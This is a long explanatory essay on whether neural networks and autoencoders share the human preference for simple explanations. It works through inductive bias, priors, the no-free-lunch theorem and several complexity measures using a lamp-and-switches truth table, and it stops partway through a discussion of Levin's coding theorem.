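# Do neural networks and autoencoders share the human preference for simple explanations?

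## The question and the terms it needs

When someone has seen only part of a pattern, there are many ways to fill in the rest that fit everything seen so far. Simplicity bias is the tendency to end up with one of the simpler ones. Machine learning researchers use the term for this tendency in artificial neural networks, the adjustable formulas behind most current AI systems. Philosophers and psychologists have discussed a similar tendency in people for much longer, usually under the name Occam's razor. Determining whether the two tendencies are alike is harder than determining whether each exists.

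If seven switches control a lamp, they have 2^7 = 128 possible settings. A truth table lists each setting in its own row, with a 1 if the lamp is on and a 0 if it is off. A network trained on 64 of the rows can be asked to predict the other 64, and a person can be given the same task. If the lamp is on exactly when the third switch is up in every visible row, the person will probably conclude that the lamp follows the third switch and fill in the hidden rows accordingly. The network may well give the same answers. But each hidden row could hold a 0 or a 1, so 2^64 complete tables, about 18 billion billion, agree with the visible rows. In one of them, the lamp is on in the hidden rows exactly when the third switch is down.

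### Weights and functions

A plain neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by an adjustable number (a weight), adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The last unit's output counts as a 1 if it is above a threshold and as a 0 if it is below. Training starts from random weights. An algorithm, usually some version of stochastic gradient descent, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on some of the training rows, then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this, often until the network gets every training row right.

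The function is the resulting rule from inputs to outputs. For the lamp, it is just the full column of 128 answers. Many settings of the weights give the same function. Swapping two units within a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output unchanged. Doubling all the weights that feed the last unit doubles its number but keeps it on the same side of a threshold at zero. Whether a network has learned something simple depends on the function and can't be judged from the network's size, because a network with millions of weights can compute "the lamp follows the third switch".

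*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) uses a truth table of this size as a model system. Its network has ten layers, with forty units in each hidden layer, and more than 13,000 weights for 64 training rows. A network with more weights than data points is called overparameterised. Such networks are traditionally expected to overfit, meaning that they match the training data, including its accidents and noise, and do badly on new data.

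A network this flexible can represent essentially any of the 2^64 completions, and nearly all of them are useless. A completion picked at random gets 32 of the 64 hidden rows right on average, and only about one in 26,000 gets at least 48 right. If trained networks generalise, meaning that they do well on rows outside the training data, then something besides the 64 visible rows must make training favour particular completions.

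### Inductive bias, prior and posterior

That something is the inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner choose one function over others that fit the training data equally well. The essay *Inductive Bias* gives a definition from Tom Mitchell's machine learning textbook, in which the bias consists of the assumptions one would have to add to the data for the learner's outputs to follow deductively. If we add the assumption "only one switch matters" to the visible rows of the lamp table, it follows that the third switch controls the lamp, provided no other switch moved in step with it in those rows.

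An assumption of that sort rules some solutions out altogether, but a bias can also be a matter of degree. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the term soft inductive bias for a preference that favors some solutions without excluding the others, and illustrates it with curve fitting. A strict assumption would allow only straight lines. A soft bias would allow polynomials of very high order but penalize every coefficient, with steeper penalties for the higher powers. If the data points lie on a line, countless wiggly curves also pass through them all, but the straight line is chosen because it has the smallest penalty. If the data bend, the fitted curve can use the higher powers.

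Wilson argues that large networks have a soft bias of this kind, even if nobody wrote the penalty down. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call such a bias implicit for that reason. They distinguish it from regularisation, the older practice of giving up some accuracy on the training data for a simpler result. In the lamp case, every candidate fits all 64 rows, so the bias only chooses among them and gives up no accuracy.

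Probability gives a way to write this down. A prior is a probability for each hypothesis before the data come in, and a posterior is its probability afterwards. For a network, the prior over functions, P(f), has a concrete meaning: draw the weights at random, do no training at all, and see which function comes out. P(f) is the chance that it is f. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior after a training set S:

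P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S)

Here P(S | f) is 1 if f agrees with all 64 visible rows and 0 otherwise, and P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that agree. The data therefore rule out every function that disagrees with them but don't change the relative probabilities of the rest. The remaining functions differ only on the hidden rows, so the prior alone determines their ranking. If the third-switch table was a million times as probable as some irregular completion before the data, it is still a million times as probable afterwards.

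Researchers who build probabilistic models of cognition also describe people's inductive biases as priors, but they use the word slightly differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a person's prior as their degree of belief in a hypothesis before observing any data. Psychologists have to infer such priors from people's judgments because they can't draw a person at random ten million times and count the results. For networks, gradient descent adjusts one set of weights step by step rather than eliminating candidates, so how often training ends on f is a separate quantity from the posterior in the formula. Whether the two agree is an empirical question.

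### Why some bias is unavoidable

The no-free-lunch theorem states that, averaged over all possible target functions, every learning algorithm does equally well on cases outside its training data, which for yes-or-no questions means no better than tossing a coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A learner is told whether each of six kinds is tasty and must predict the other two, which could turn out in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two of them, and neither right in the last, so its average error is one half.

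A learner therefore needs a bias. However cleverly it uses the visible rows, it can do better than chance only by favouring some completions over others, and it then does worse than chance when the correct completion is one it doesn't favour.

The theorem treats every possible target as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming a universe in which nothing can be learned, and they think Wolpert, who first proved results of this kind, gave no good reason for the assumption. Without it, the theorem shows only that for any rule that maps data to conclusions, there is some situation in which that rule fails and another succeeds. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the counterpart for Bayesian reasoners, that any prior suits some circumstances and not others. These results show that some bias is necessary, but not that it must be a bias towards simplicity.

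Justifying a preference for simplicity in particular requires a further premise about the world. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that almost all the datasets in the theorem's average are patternless, while the ones people care about have a great deal of structure. If so, a preference for simple functions would help in practice. The theorem still requires gains on some problems to be offset by losses on others, but Mingard and colleagues point out that the loss on any one problem can be small. Complicated truth tables vastly outnumber simple ones, so a learner can do far better than chance on the simple tables and only very slightly worse than chance on each of the others.

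Whether the theorem applies to people is less clear. Sterkenburg and Grünwald restrict it to rules that fully determine which conclusion follows from which data, and everyday human reasoning may not be such a rule. But *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that human and artificial learners face the same underlying problem, because many solutions fit the data and something else has to select one.

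### Autoencoders and language models

The lamp table is an example of supervised learning, in which someone supplies the right answer for every training input. Two other training tasks matter here, and neither needs answers supplied from outside.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, such as a picture. This would be trivial if the network could just pass the input along, so designers usually force it through a short internal code, perhaps a few dozen numbers. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the picture into the code, and another part, the decoder, has to rebuild the picture from the code alone. The training pictures determine what the network should output for those pictures, but they leave open what it does with every other input. They also leave open which internal code it uses, so the lamp problem arises here twice, in a new form.

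A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Here too, the evidence can fit more than one rule. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 continues with 32 if the rule is doubling, but with 31 if each term is the largest number of regions a disc can be divided into by joining points on its edge with straight lines, starting with one point and adding one each time. Unlike the other networks, language models also produce explanations in words. The explanation a model writes when asked is different from the function it computes, so a finding that one is simple does not show that the other is.

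### Occam's razor as a rule and as a habit

The usual wording of Occam's razor, that one should not multiply entities without necessity, comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Punch, who attributed it to the medieval friar William of Ockham. Nobody has found the phrase in Ockham's works. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* gives a modern version, which says that when rival theories all agree with the data and are otherwise equal, the simplest is the best. Like an inductive bias, the razor applies when the data fit several theories equally well.

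Stated this way, it is a rule for inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes two readings of it. On the epistemic reading, it is rational to believe the simpler theory. On the methodological reading, it is only rational to adopt that theory as a working hypothesis. Either reading needs a defence, and philosophers have not agreed on one. David Hume thought that a closely related belief, that the future will resemble the past, comes from habit and custom and has no rational justification.

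Elliott Sober distinguishes the razor as a rule from the razor as a habit in his 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Philosophers have mostly asked why scientists should use the principle, but one can also ask whether humans and other organisms do use something like it in perception, memory and thought. For instance, viewers of a film see solid objects moving, though the film is a series of still pictures, and perhaps something like the razor is at work in that. Studying the habit requires evidence that people have it and of how far it goes, rather than a justification for it.

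Only the habit has a counterpart in a neural network. A network follows no maxim, but its training tends to end on some functions rather than others. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the name "simplicity bias" suggests more than this. Classical learning theory has theorems linking performance on new data to the simplicity of a whole class of candidate functions, which is roughly how few different patterns the class can fit. Recent explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual function the network learns, and they know of no comparable theorem for that. In their view, these explanations use the word "simplicity" in place of a proof. If they are right, even a strong simplicity bias need not be a reason to believe a network's answers.

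The word "simple" is ambiguous. Philosophers distinguish elegance (having few and concise principles) from parsimony (postulating few kinds of thing), and the two often conflict. Astronomers who postulated Neptune before anyone had observed it kept the laws of motion simple by adding an object to the solar system. Formal measures of simplicity have a different problem, because a description that is short in one language may be long in another.

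### Three questions in one

"Do networks share the human preference for simple explanations?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

Testing whether networks are biased towards simple functions requires a stated measure of complexity and a baseline for comparison. If the true rule for the lamp is simple and a network finds it, the 64 rows may just have given enough information to identify the rule. Evidence of a bias requires that, among the functions that fit the rows equally well, training ends on the simpler ones more often than it would if each had an equal chance.

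**Is the bias inherent?** An inherent bias is present before any data, or appears regardless of what the data are. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the truth-table study, separates three things that could account for a network's success: its architecture, the training algorithm and structure in the data. A bias that shows up with random weights does not come from data. One that comes from gradient descent might appear on any dataset, but only once training begins. A bias can also be learned from data. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* stresses that networks already trained on large bodies of data can have entirely different inductive biases from networks that start from scratch. It is similarly difficult to tell whether a bias in people is inherent, and *From Priors to Predictions* (2025)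 allows that human reasoning may depend on both innate knowledge and experience.

**Does it resemble the human preference?** Resemblance could mean at least three things. The first is that networks and people favour the same explanations. Two learners can both prefer simplicity and still disagree about which explanation is simpler, as scientists do over whether chimpanzees understand what others see. Some researchers think it simpler to credit chimpanzees only with rules about how people behave. Others reply that this takes a new rule for every experiment, and that a single capacity for reading minds would cover them all. Resemblance could also mean that the bias works the same way in both. A person may compare two explanations and drop the longer one, whereas training a network involves only a long run of small changes to the weights. If a person and a network completed the lamp table in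 the same way, that would therefore be weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

The source of the bias also matters, and language models are a special case because they learn from text that people wrote. If people prefer simple explanations and write accordingly, a model could acquire the same preference from their text. Its close resemblance to people would then not show whether neural networks are inherently biased toward simplicity.

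## Ways to measure simplicity, and cases where they disagree

Researchers can measure the complexity of the column of outputs in a truth table, of a formula or program that would produce that column, or of the weights of the network that computes it. For a lamp controlled by switches, all these measures score the rule "always off" as simple, but they give very different scores to parity, the rule that the lamp is on when an odd number of switches is up.

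### The shortest program

The most general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints an object and then stops. For a string x of 0s and 1s,

K_U(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

where p is a program and U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, including one that imitates another computer. For the seven-switch lamp, x is the column of 128 outputs. A program for 128 zeros is short. For an irregular column, the best program is usually one that contains the whole column, so K is about 128 bits.

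Most columns are irregular because there are few short programs. Fewer than one column in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the column. Mingard and colleagues write that the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K.

The value of K depends on the machine and its programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two standard universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

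|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The reason is that we can write a program for U that imitates V and put it in front of V's shortest program for x. The combination runs on U and prints x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the imitator. The same argument works with U and V swapped. Since the imitator is the same for every string, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) can use a single constant for LISP and Python.

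This helps with long strings but hardly with short ones. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, expected reasonable choices of machine to give answers that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A few hundred bits are negligible for the text of *War and Peace*, but the lamp's entire column has only 128. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which deals with short sequences, describes the extreme case, in which any sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. The theorem therefore can't settle which of two small truth tables is simpler. The answer depends on which basic operations someone chooses first, much as an odd prediction about emeralds becomes as short to state as the usual one if the language includes "grue", a colour word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman.

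There is also no general way to compute K. To be certain that no shorter program prints x, one would have to run all the shorter programs, and some of them never stop. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) notes that K can still be approximated from above, because the length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K, and further searching may find a shorter program. Kolmogorov also admitted that his definition ignores running time, so an object can have a very short program that takes an extremely long time to finish. This matters for neural networks because a network with ten layers has a fixed number of steps to produce an answer, and some rules with short programs may need more.

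### Compression as a stand-in

Most experiments on truth tables replace K with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The method cuts a string into words from left to right. Each word is the longest stretch that can be copied from earlier in the string, plus one new symbol. If N(x) is the number of words, the version in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) is

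C_LZ(x) = log₂(n) × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2

where n is the length of the string. The two constant strings get log₂(n) instead. The logarithm is there because stating where to copy from takes about that many bits.

A lamp with three switches has eight outputs, which can be listed in order from 000 (all switches down) to 111 (all up). If the lamp follows the first switch, the column is 00001111, which splits into 0, 0001 and 111. The reversed string also has three words, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9. If the lamp follows the second switch, the column is 00110011, which splits into 0, 01, 10 and 011, and the score is 12. Yet the two rules differ only in the order in which the switches are listed. *Deep learning generalizes* acknowledges that the order of the inputs is not a feature of the function, and it treats the effect as negligible when the inputs are in numerical order. That is fair for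 seven switches, where the same two rules score 21 and 28 on a scale that runs well past 100, but with three switches the effect is a serious distortion.

Short strings cause another problem, in that the score can exceed the length of the string. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) therefore stretches or shrinks the scores to run from 0 to log₂(M), where M is the number of possible outputs:

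K̃(x) = log₂(M) × [C_LZ(x) − min C_LZ] / [max C_LZ − min C_LZ]

This puts the scores on a sensible scale but leaves their order as it was.

A low Lempel-Ziv score on a long string means that the string has a short description, namely the list of copying instructions. A high score means only that copying earlier stretches didn't help, so a short description may still exist. For example, the digits of π get a high score although a short program can print them. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) makes the same point about pseudorandom number generators, which are designed to produce output that looks complex.

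Entropy is a cruder measure of complexity. It depends only on the proportions of 0s and 1s, so the repeating string 10101010 gets the highest possible value. Since entropy and Lempel-Ziv complexity tend to rise together, a correlation with one might be due to the other. *Deep learning generalizes* checked this by training networks only on target tables with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The networks still made more errors on hidden rows when the target had a higher Lempel-Ziv score, which entropy could not explain.

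*Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the better stand-ins on strings of 200 bits. Nearly all random strings are complex, so the study used a sampling method that draws equally from every level of complexity. The 1976 Lempel-Ziv measure and context tree weighting, which scores a string by how well a statistical model predicts each next bit, ordered the strings in much the same way, although they work on different principles. The 1978 Lempel-Ziv method and a measure built from tables of small Turing machines often disagreed, each giving low scores to strings that the other rated as complex.

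Lempel-Ziv scores are also more sensitive to small changes in simple strings. Flipping one bit of a typical string changed both scores by 3.0 on average. When Erturk and colleagues gave simple strings equal weight, one flip changed the 1976 score by 7.8 and the 1978 score by 36. A network that learns a simple rule but makes one error can therefore look much more complicated by one measure than by the other. Agreement on random strings is weak evidence that the measures agree on simple strings, which random sampling misses and which are the ones that matter for simplicity bias.

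### Paying for the rule and for its exceptions

Scientific data rarely fit a rule perfectly. Minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, allows for this by adding two costs:

L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data D once H is known. In *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, Grünwald and Roos (2019) sum up the principle as the claim that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation.

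Suppose the lamp follows the third switch in 62 of the 64 visible rows. Naming one of seven switches takes three bits, giving the number of exceptions takes seven, and locating each exception among the 64 rows takes six. The total is 22 bits, compared with 64 for copying out the column. With nine exceptions, the total rises to 64 bits and the rule saves nothing. When several rules fit every row, the part of the description that lists exceptions is the same length for each, so the rules differ only in L(H), the length of the rule itself.

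The best code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of known probability p, so an event with probability 1/8 takes three bits. If a hypothesis H is encoded in −log₂ P(H) bits, where P(H) is its prior probability, then the hypothesis with the shortest total description also has the highest posterior probability. Choosing a code for hypotheses therefore amounts to choosing a prior, and the result can be no more neutral than that choice.

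To measure a neural network's simplicity by code length, someone has to design the code. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) encode the units, the connections and the weights, writing each weight as a fraction. Their code for the weight 1/10 is short, while their code for the smaller weight 0.02234 is long because it becomes 1117/50,000. A different code could reverse this ranking, since 1/10 has no exact finite form in ordinary binary notation. They prefer this method to penalising large weights because a small weight with many decimal places can store a lot of memorised data. However, gradient descent can't minimise such a code length directly, because the length doesn't change smoothly with the weights.

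### Formulas and sensitivity on three switches

A truth table can also be written as a logical formula. A common restricted form is disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or of ands". A literal is a variable or its negation. "And" joins literals into terms, and "or" joins the terms. With switches a, b and c, the formula (a and b) or (not c) has three literals. One measure of a table's complexity is the number of literals in its shortest formula. *Approximation of biased Boolean functions of small total influence by DNF's* (2017) instead counts terms, and *Deep learning generalizes* counts logical operations as one of its measures for the functions that networks with random weights compute.

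Sensitivity needs no formula. At a given setting x, the sensitivity s_f(x) is the number of switches that would change the output if someone flipped that switch alone. The average over all 2^n settings is

AS(f) = (1/2^n) × Σ_x s_f(x)

*Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) gives an equivalent definition. Each switch has some probability that flipping it changes the output at a random setting, and the average sensitivity is the sum of these probabilities.

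The four lamps in the table show how the scores compare. The third lamp follows the first switch, except when the other two switches are both down, in which case it does the opposite. The first switch alone therefore predicts the lamp's state in six of the eight rows.

| Rule for the lamp | Outputs, 000 to 111 | Average sensitivity | Literals in shortest "or of ands" | Lempel-Ziv score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
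| Always off | 00000000 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Follows the first switch | 00001111 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| First switch, with two exceptions | 10000111 | 2 | 7 | 10.5 |
| Parity | 01101001 | 3 | 12 | 15 |

The third lamp's shortest formula is (a and b) or (a and c) or (not a and not b and not c), which has 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 literals. The lamp's sensitivities over the eight rows are 3, 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 and 1, which average to 2. Parity changes whenever any switch is flipped, so its sensitivity is 3 in every row. Parity is on in four rows, and each needs its own term of three literals, which makes 12 literals in total.

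All three measures rank the four rules in the same order, but the gaps between the rules differ by measure. The two exceptions add six literals to the one-switch rule but raise its Lempel-Ziv score by only 1.5. The agreement on order also depends on which switch the lamp follows. If it follows the second switch, the one-switch rule scores 12 by Lempel-Ziv, more than the rule with exceptions.

The positions of the exceptions also matter. Suppose the lamp follows the first switch except at 100, where it is off, and at 011, where it is on. This is again one rule with two exceptions, but now the average sensitivity is 1.5 and the shortest formula has six literals. It is also the majority rule, in which the lamp is on when at least two switches are up, so it can be stated without exceptions in a language that has a word for "majority".

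### Parity at greater length

On three switches, parity is the most complicated of the four by every measure in the table. With more switches, the measures disagree. A program for parity only has to count the switches that are up and report whether the total is odd. It is the same for any number of switches, apart from the few bits needed to state that number, so K stays very small.

The shortest "or of ands" grows exponentially with the number of switches. Each term must mention all n switches, because a term that left one out could be true with that switch on or off, leaving the lamp on in both cases, whereas flipping any switch changes the parity. Each term therefore covers exactly one row. The lamp is on in half of the rows, so the formula has n × 2^(n−1) literals, which is 448 for seven switches and more than ten million for twenty. If the language also allows "exclusive or", which is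 true when exactly one of two things is true, n literals are enough.

Parity also has the highest sensitivity possible. In a table filled in by coin tosses, flipping one switch changes the output half the time, so the average sensitivity is about n/2. For seven switches that is 3.5, while parity scores 7. By this measure parity is twice as complicated as a random table, although its shortest program is far shorter than that of almost any random table. If a network fails to learn parity, that is evidence of a bias towards low sensitivity and, if anything, evidence against a bias towards short programs.

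Conversely, a rule can have low average sensitivity but a long description. Suppose a lamp with seven switches is on in only ten scattered rows of its 128-row truth table. Its average sensitivity is at most 1.1, about the same as for a one-switch rule, but there are so many ways to choose the ten rows that a typical choice takes about 48 bits to specify. A lamp that is on only when all seven switches are up has an even lower average sensitivity, about 0.11, though its output depends on every switch.

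*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) defends sensitivity as a measure of complexity because it is the counterpart, for truth tables, of how smooth a curve is. The output of a function with low sensitivity usually depends on only a few inputs, and sensitivity measures are mathematically related to other measures of complexity, such as the number of inputs a decision tree must check. Unlike K, sensitivity is also practical to estimate, by flipping inputs and watching the output.

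*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) raises the possibility that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, may appear biased towards low sensitivity only because more such functions exist. A short argument rules this out for average sensitivity. If a table's output is reversed wherever an odd number of switches is up, flips that used to change the output now leave it unchanged, and vice versa, so an average sensitivity of s becomes n − s, where n is the number of switches. Tables with low average sensitivity are therefore exactly as numerous as tables with correspondingly high average sensitivity, and if a network produces far more of the low ones, the imbalance comes from the network.

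### Frequency and rank

Fourier analysis breaks a signal into slow and fast waves, and something similar works for truth tables. Write +1 for "up" and "on" and −1 for "down" and "off". Every table is then a unique weighted sum of products of switches:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) × Π_{i in S} x_i

S runs over all sets of switches, and the number of switches in S plays the part of frequency. A constant has frequency 0, a one-switch rule has frequency 1, and parity consists of the single product with frequency n. The lamp with two exceptions is (x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. The squared coefficients always add up to 1, and *Bounds on the Average Sensitivity of Nested Canalizing Functions* (2012) gives the formula that connects them to sensitivity:

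AS(f) = Σ_S |S| × f̂(S)²

For the lamp with exceptions, this comes to (1 + 2 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2, as before. Average sensitivity equals average frequency, so an experiment that finds a bias in both has found only one bias.

Functions of real numbers are harder to score. A steep straight line changes a lot when the input changes, while a faint wiggle changes little, yet the line is the simpler curve. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, object on these grounds to measures based on how much a network's output moves. Their alternative splits images into bands, from broad shading to fine texture, and divides the sensitivity to the lowest band by the sensitivity to the highest:

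Ratio = S_low / S_high

They tried this on versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after altering one of its components to try to strengthen simplicity bias. In one version the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42 as the alteration grew stronger, while an older measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. In a larger version the ratio rose less steadily. "Frequency" here refers to the picture, not the function the network computes, so a network could depend on broad shading in a very complicated way and still get a high ratio.

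*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) finds that every token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model's input has some influence on the output. Defining simplicity as dependence on a few inputs therefore suits language models badly, even if most of the influence comes from a few positions.

Matrix rank applies to grids of numbers, such as the weights between two layers. The rank is the smallest r for which an m-by-n grid can be written as the product of an m-by-r grid and an r-by-n grid. A 1,000-by-1,000 grid has a million entries, but if its rank is 10, then 20,000 numbers describe it. A tiny amount of noise usually raises the exact rank to its maximum, so researchers often look for the lowest rank that comes close enough. Rank also depends on how the values are arranged and encoded. For example, the lamp's 128 outputs can be arranged in a grid with the settings of three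 switches down the side and those of the other four along the top. Parity then has rank 2 if the outputs are written as 0 and 1, and rank 1 if they are written as +1 and −1, which is the lowest rank possible for any grid that isn't all zeros. Parity is therefore among the simplest rules by rank, even though it has the highest sensitivity.

### Measuring the weights

The local learning coefficient is a score for a trained network's weights and their surroundings. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the parameters give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a set of weights where the error is at a local minimum. They then consider the volume V(ε) of nearby weights whose error is higher by less than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks too, in the simplest case as

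V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The coefficient is the exponent λ. Suppose there are two weights and the error is w₁² + w₂². The region with error below ε is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the error is w₁²w₂⁴, the low-error region is a cross with long arms and λ = 1/4. Halving ε halves the area of the disc but reduces the area of the cross by only about 16 per cent. The second solution is simpler in the sense that staying inside the cross requires less precision. In a well-behaved model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, so it depends only on the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much lower.

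Lau and colleagues estimate λ by making small random changes to the weights near the solution and measuring how much the error rises on average. Unlike K, this estimate depends on the data as well as the function, because the data determine which weight changes cause errors.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect λ with description length in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They prove that some two-part code needs only λ log n bits more than the ideal code for n data points, plus smaller terms. They also compared estimates of λ with how far Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters could be compressed before their error rose past a set limit. Models with higher estimated λ were generally harder to compress. Nobody knows the true λ of models this large, so the comparison also tested the estimates.

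The code in their proof gives short descriptions to hypotheses that occupy a large volume of weights. Urdshals and colleagues say this makes a hypothesis simple according to the model's own implicit bias. The measure is therefore well suited to following one network through training, but poorly suited to testing whether networks prefer simple functions, because the prior P(f), the share of random weights that compute f, is also a volume. If "simple" means "takes up a lot of volume", the claim that random networks tend to compute simple functions is true almost by definition. That test needs a measure defined independently of the network, such as formula length or Lempel-Ziv complexity.

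### One function or a flexible family

All these measures apply to a single function or a single trained network. An explanation can also be complicated because it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. Bayesian statistics penalises this flexibility even when every hypothesis starts with the same prior probability.

Suppose a single point appears on a sheet of paper at (0, 1/2), and there are two explanations for it. Under M₁, it came from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of unit width centred at (0, 0). Under M₂, it came from a cloud of the same shape centred somewhere on the line segment from (−1/2, 1) to (1/2, 1), with every position equally likely. The point is 1/2 from the centre in M₁ and 1/2 from the nearest possible centre in M₂, so the best version of M₂ fits exactly as well as M₁.

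The density of such a cloud at distance r from its centre is (1/2π) × e^(−r²/2). For M₁ this gives

p(X | M₁) = (1/2π) × e^(−1/8)

For M₂ the centre is (u, 1) for some unknown u between −1/2 and 1/2, and its squared distance from the point is u² + 1/4. The probability of the data under M₂ is the average over all values of u:

p(X | M₂) = (1/2π) × e^(−1/8) × ∫ e^(−u²/2) du ≈ (1/2π) × e^(−1/8) × 0.960

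with the integral running from −1/2 to 1/2. The number 0.960 is the Bayesian Occam factor. Only u = 0 fits as well as M₁, and every other position fits worse, so averaging lowers the score. The evidence favours M₁ by 1/0.960, or about 1.04 to 1. For someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand, M₁ now has a probability of 51 per cent.

That preference is slight, but it grows with flexibility. If the segment were ten units long instead of one, the same point would favour M₁ by about 4 to 1. Psychologists have used such comparisons to test whether people also allow for flexibility.

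The clouds in M₂ have the same shape as the cloud in M₁ and differ only in position, so none of them is more complicated. The penalty applies to the family as a whole, and it depends on the assumption that all positions are equally likely. If M₂ assigned nearly all the probability to centres near the middle of the segment, there would be almost no penalty.

Grünwald and Roos describe a way to score a family without such an assumption. Each possible dataset is assigned the probability that the family's best-fitting member gives it, and the family's complexity is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. A family with one member scores 0. For the 64 visible rows of the lamp, "it follows one of the seven switches" scores log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, as long as no two switches match in all 64 rows. "Any table at all" scores 64 bits, because each possible column has a member that fits it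 perfectly.

On this last measure, a large network ranks with "any table at all", even if the function it ends up computing is "follow the third switch". Its Bayesian penalty can still be small. When all tables are equally likely, each possible column for the 64 visible rows has a probability of 2^−64. But if random weights give much of their probability to simple tables, a simple column has a probability far higher than 2^−64, and the network's ability to fit all the other columns adds little to its penalty.

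## The bias of untrained networks towards simple functions

Testing whether random weights give much of their probability to simple tables requires no training. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers draw every weight at random from a fixed distribution, feed the network all 128 settings of the seven switches, and write down a 1 for each output of at least 0.5 and a 0 for each lower one. The resulting column of 128 digits is the function that those weights compute. The researchers then draw new weights and repeat. The share of draws that give a particular column estimates its P(f), which they can plot against the column's Lempel-Ziv complexity.

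There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible columns. If they were all equally likely, the chance of seeing any column twice in a hundred million draws would be below 1 in 10^22. But some columns come up repeatedly, so the draws clearly favour some functions, and the plot shows whether those are the simple ones. A hundred million draws can't measure probabilities much below 10^−8, though, and almost every function has a probability lower than that.

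### The first results

The parameter-function map takes a network's weights to the function the network computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) sampled random weights for networks built from ReLU units, which replace a negative sum with zero and pass on a positive one unchanged. P(f), the probability that random weights produce the function f, fell roughly exponentially as the Lempel-Ziv complexity of f rose, and the choice of distribution for the weights made little difference. The bias does not depend on using Lempel-Ziv complexity as the measure, since Mingard and colleagues cite work that used sensitivity instead and found that random networks compute functions far less sensitive than randomly chosen ones.

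A year later, *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gave a proof for a very small case, the perceptron. A perceptron is a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. The proof shows that if no constant is added to the sum and the random weights are suitably symmetric, the number of 1s in the perceptron's column is equally likely to take any possible value.

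One can check this by hand with two switches. The row with both switches down always gives 0, and the other three rows depend on the signs of w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂. If both weights are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, the column has no 1s. If both are positive, which is equally likely, it has three. Otherwise the signs differ, and the weight with the larger magnitude determines the row with both switches up. The column then has one or two 1s, each with an overall probability of a quarter.

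With seven switches, the number of 1s runs from 0 to 127, so each value has probability 1/128. Only one column has no 1s, so "always off" has probability 1/128. The columns with 64 1s have the same total probability, but it is divided among a great many functions.

A column can be simple without having few 1s. In the column 010101..., for example, the lamp follows the last switch, and there are as many 1s as 0s. The study found that this column, too, was much more common than the average column with equal numbers of 1s and 0s. It also proved that in infinitely wide ReLU networks, each added layer strengthens the bias towards lopsided columns.

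### Why common functions should be simple

The usual explanation starts from a theorem about computers that Leonid Levin proved in 1974. Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit until the machine has a complete program. Let P_U(x) be the probability that the machine U then prints x. Levin's coding theorem states that

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P_U(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+d)

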